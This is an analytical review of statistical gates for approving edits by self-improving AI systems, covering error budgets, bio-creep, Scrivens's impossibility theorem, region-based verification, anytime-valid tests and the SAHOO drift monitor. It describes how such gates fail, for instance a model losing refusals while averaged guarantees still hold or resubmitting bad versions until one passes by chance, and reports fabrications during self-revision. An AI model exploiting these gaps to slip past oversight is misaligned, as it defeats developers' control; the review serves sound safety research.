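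Testing several properties makes good edits harder to approve, because an edit that damages nothing must pass every test. With ten independent tests at 80% power, it would do so only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 98% power on each test, which requires roughly 12,700 prompts per version instead of 5,900. Each test can still use the full error rate, because an edit that damages one property must pass the test for that property to be approved.

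All these figures assume that the judge of the answers is accurate, which a model judging its own work may not be.

### Small losses that add up

A margin of one percentage point per edit can allow a large loss over time. If each edit lowers the refusal rate by just under a point, every comparison with the previous version can pass, even though twenty edits lower the rate from 95% to about 75%.

Medical statisticians call this gradual deterioration bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it in software that a manufacturer keeps updating. The software regularly deteriorated under approval policies that did not guarantee error rates. Policies that controlled the error rate limited the deterioration without blocking many useful updates.

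Comparing every version with the original prevents the twenty-point loss, because the total permitted fall is then one point however many edits the model makes. The error budget is still necessary because a model that keeps submitting bad versions will eventually have one accepted by chance.

If each new version is compared with the original, early edits can use up the allowed loss. A version that has already lost 0.9 points is only 0.1 points inside the limit. Confirming this would take about a hundred times as many prompts as for a version that had lost nothing, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of that margin. In practice the gate would reject almost every later version, including those that did no further damage. Developers would then have to restore some of the lost refusals or decide openly to accept a larger fall.

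A related approach sets separate requirements for the tasks an agent fails and the tasks it already handles. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their prompts, tools and code while the language model stays fixed. If an agent fails a share Z of its tasks, and its scores on the others may change by up to d on average, then improvement on the failed tasks must raise the overall score by more than (1 − Z)d. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, with d at five points, that means raising the overall score by more than four points, or the average score on the failed tasks by more than 20.

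Cai and colleagues prove that the gains from accepted changes add up relative to the original agent, with a stated probability of error. They also prove that this rule can approve nothing once the agent's score reaches 1 − (1 − Z)d minus the measurement error, because it treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. With the same five-point limit and one point of measurement error, this ceiling is 94.25%, so the rule cannot approve any change to an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time. A rule that uses each candidate's own measured losses can still approve some changes above the ceiling.

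These guarantees apply to the average score over all tasks. If harmful requests make up 1% of the tasks, a model that no longer refuses any of them lowers its average by at most one percentage point, so the guarantee can hold even though the model has lost a protected property.

### An impossibility theorem and its exceptions

Testing forever raises a harder problem. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a work from March 2026, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk limited and still approve improvements without end. Let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The two conditions are

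Σ fₙ < ∞ and Σ tₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps the expected number of accepted unsafe changes finite. The second rules out a gate that is safe only because it eventually rejects every change.

The difficulty is that safe and unsafe changes can look alike to the gate. To accept fewer unsafe changes, it has to reject anything that resembles one, including many safe changes. Scrivens expresses this as

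tₙ ≤ C fₙ^β

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose the gate lets fₙ shrink as 1/n² and β is 0.75. Then tₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and these terms have a finite sum. The gate will approve only a limited number of safe changes on average, even if it runs forever.

The theorem assumes that the overlap stays the same over time, that changes come from a continuous range, and that fₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. The last assumption is a serious restriction, because a designer can choose a budget that shrinks more slowly and still has a finite sum, such as a multiple of 1/(n log²n). Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate may meet both conditions under such a budget. The impossibility result therefore applies only to a class of budgets and does not rule out every gate that uses a classifier.

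A system that makes finitely many changes avoids the contradiction, since both sums are finite, but accepting fewer unsafe changes still means rejecting more safe ones. Scrivens calculates this trade-off for measurements that follow two bell curves, one for safe changes and one for unsafe ones. If the curves are one standard deviation apart and the false-acceptance rates add up to 1 across all the changes, the best gate approves about 9 of 100 safe changes, and only 87 of a million.

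Better evidence can let a gate approve many more safe edits at the same risk. If twenty edits share a total risk of 5%, each is allowed 0.25%. When the test-score curves for safe and unsafe edits are one standard deviation apart, the best gate would approve about 3.5% of safe edits, or fewer than one of the twenty. At four standard deviations, it would approve 88%, or about 18. That increase would take sixteen times as many prompts, because the distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of prompts.

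For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to repeated testing if the tests keep growing and harmful changes are never vanishingly small, because the overlap then shrinks and the theorem's assumptions fail. Wu and colleagues similarly prove that their own gate will almost surely accept only finitely many edits when the evidence for each edit has a fixed limit. They add that this doesn't mean every safe system must stop improving.

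### Verification without a sample

Scrivens's other way around the theorem is to prove that a whole region of settings is safe. Start with a controller for a simulated robot that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. Suppose also that changing its parameters by one unit can shift its path by at most L. Any controller within a radius of

r = m/L

then shifts the path by less than m and avoids the obstacles. The gate accepts a change if it stays inside this radius. When the system reaches the edge, it can verify its new position and draw a new region around it.

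This argument is sound for the listed scenarios if L is correct. But it falls outside the theorem because it removes the overlap, not because verification differs fundamentally from classification. The region contains only safe settings, so an accept-or-reject rule can use it without risk. Every exact parameter setting is either safe or unsafe, but overlap arises when the gate uses only a summary of the setting, such as a few measurements or a test score.

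In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 learned gates on a 240-parameter controller, and none met both conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average, while another rejected everything after step 42. The runs lasted at most 500 steps, so they can't settle whether an infinite sum is finite. At least twelve of the gates took all 240 parameters as input, where the theorem's overlap doesn't exist, so their failures show that the boundary is hard to learn.

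The region-based gate accepted all 500 of its changes without an error, but those changes were about one-thirtieth the size of the ones given to the learned gates. At the larger size, a typical change would have been about twenty times the permitted radius, and the gate would have rejected nearly every change.

For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated mathematically guaranteed limits on L, though the radius at that size was only about 0.00003. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens estimated L and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. The gate accepted 79% of training steps with no detected violation, but a later test with a stricter set of 50 prompts found 20 violations that the simpler safety check had missed. The proof therefore covers only the small controllers, and applying the method to language models is still experimental. Even a guaranteed limit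 on L would protect only the behaviour that the safety check measures.

### When a model can learn anything

Another limit applies when a system changes what it can represent. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that can enlarge the set of rules it chooses from. The VC dimension of such a set is the largest number of examples for which the set can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For example, rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points.

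If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can eventually match any data, including random labels. A perfect score on that data then provides no evidence about how the agent will perform on new cases. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the whole set of rules it could reach has a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension at each step isn't enough, because the dimension may grow without limit as the steps continue.

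One proposed gate for accepting a model's own changes fixes a maximum capacity K in advance and requires every change to improve the validation score by a margin. With high probability, each accepted change then provably reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 20%, the best achievable error is 5% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

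This gate lets the agent reuse one validation set for many changes, but it requires a margin that grows roughly with √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. For a large neural network, K is typically at least comparable to the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need billions of examples for a useful guarantee. Testing one frozen version on fresh data, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids this dependence on K.

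The proof assumes that all the data comes independently from one unchanging source, and that the agent can't weaken the gate. It concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible source of data, so an agent beyond the limit may still learn well from the data it encounters. The result also measures error on only one task, so staying within the limit doesn't prevent an agent from losing a value that the task doesn't test.

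### Edits that change their own test conditions

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over repeated approvals require data from the same source throughout. This requirement is hard to meet when a model's behaviour affects the data it receives. For example, a programming assistant that becomes better at difficult problems may start to receive more of them.

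Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) proposed a gate for this situation. Unlike an ordinary test, an anytime-valid test stays valid even if the tester checks the result after every observation and stops whenever it looks convincing. Checking an ordinary test that often makes it more likely to produce a pass by chance.

A tester can build such a test by betting on the new version. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the new version beats the old one on a prompt, and halves it whenever the new version loses. If the new version is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the stake must reach 20, which takes at least eight wins. For the tenth edit in Wu and colleagues' original budget, it must reach about 3,290, which takes at least twenty.

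Sengupta's gate uses a related method to find a lower bound on the improvement, then subtracts a penalty for the shift that the edit causes:

adjusted bound = lower bound on gain − ε × W

W measures the distance between the old and new score distributions, and ε measures how sensitive the test conditions are to changes in the agent. If the lower bound is 0.04 and W is 0.10, the adjusted bound is 0.01 when ε is 0.3 but −0.01 when ε is 0.5. The decision therefore depends on ε, which developers may not know. The gate also accepts bounds slightly below zero, which could let losses accumulate over successive edits.

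The error budget gives edit k a share proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). These shares have a finite sum but shrink too slowly for Scrivens's theorem to apply, so the theorem doesn't imply that this gate must stop accepting improvements.

The betting method and the finite budget rest on proved results, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved that they remain safe together when the agent proposes its own edits and changes the test conditions. The evidence from use is also thin. In live programming tests, the wider system raised the number of problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left this gate out of those runs because it took too long, so the gains don't show whether it works. Sengupta tried a version with a different purpose, but only in offline simulations.

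### SAHOO

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues emphasize monitoring more than proof in their March 2026 framework, *SAHOO*. They had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, and compared each revision with the original answer instead of the previous one. The procedure used prompts, so it resembles self-refinement more than retraining.

The Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), the distribution of answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The process stops if a round pushes the index above 0.44, if the answer satisfies none of its listed constraints, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three rounds in a row.

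| Tasks | Quality | Average drift (limit 0.44) | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident answers. Truthfulness also improved least, which suggests that repeated revision protects it poorly, at least in this model.

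The averages stayed below the limit, but individual tasks may have exceeded it. The standard deviation for programming was 0.12, so if the results were roughly normal, about one task in six was above 0.44. The index also measures how much the output changed, not whether the change was harmful. Correcting a badly wrong program can change its meaning and format a great deal, while turning "this is not safe" into "this is safe" barely changes the vocabulary.

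Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards kept the model aligned while it improved. They didn't run the same revisions without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards made a difference. They also report inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of tasks used to set the threshold (6 and 18).

The mathematical results are sketches that depend on strong assumptions, such as independent changes in quality from one round to the next. One result wrongly implies that drift grows only with the square root of the number of rounds when quality has no overall trend. The argument uses the sum of the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, and that sum grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. If quality moves up or down by 0.1 each round, the sum after 100 rounds is 10, not about 1.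 Sahoo and colleagues tried the 0.44 limit on one model, so there is no proof that staying below it preserves the model's values.
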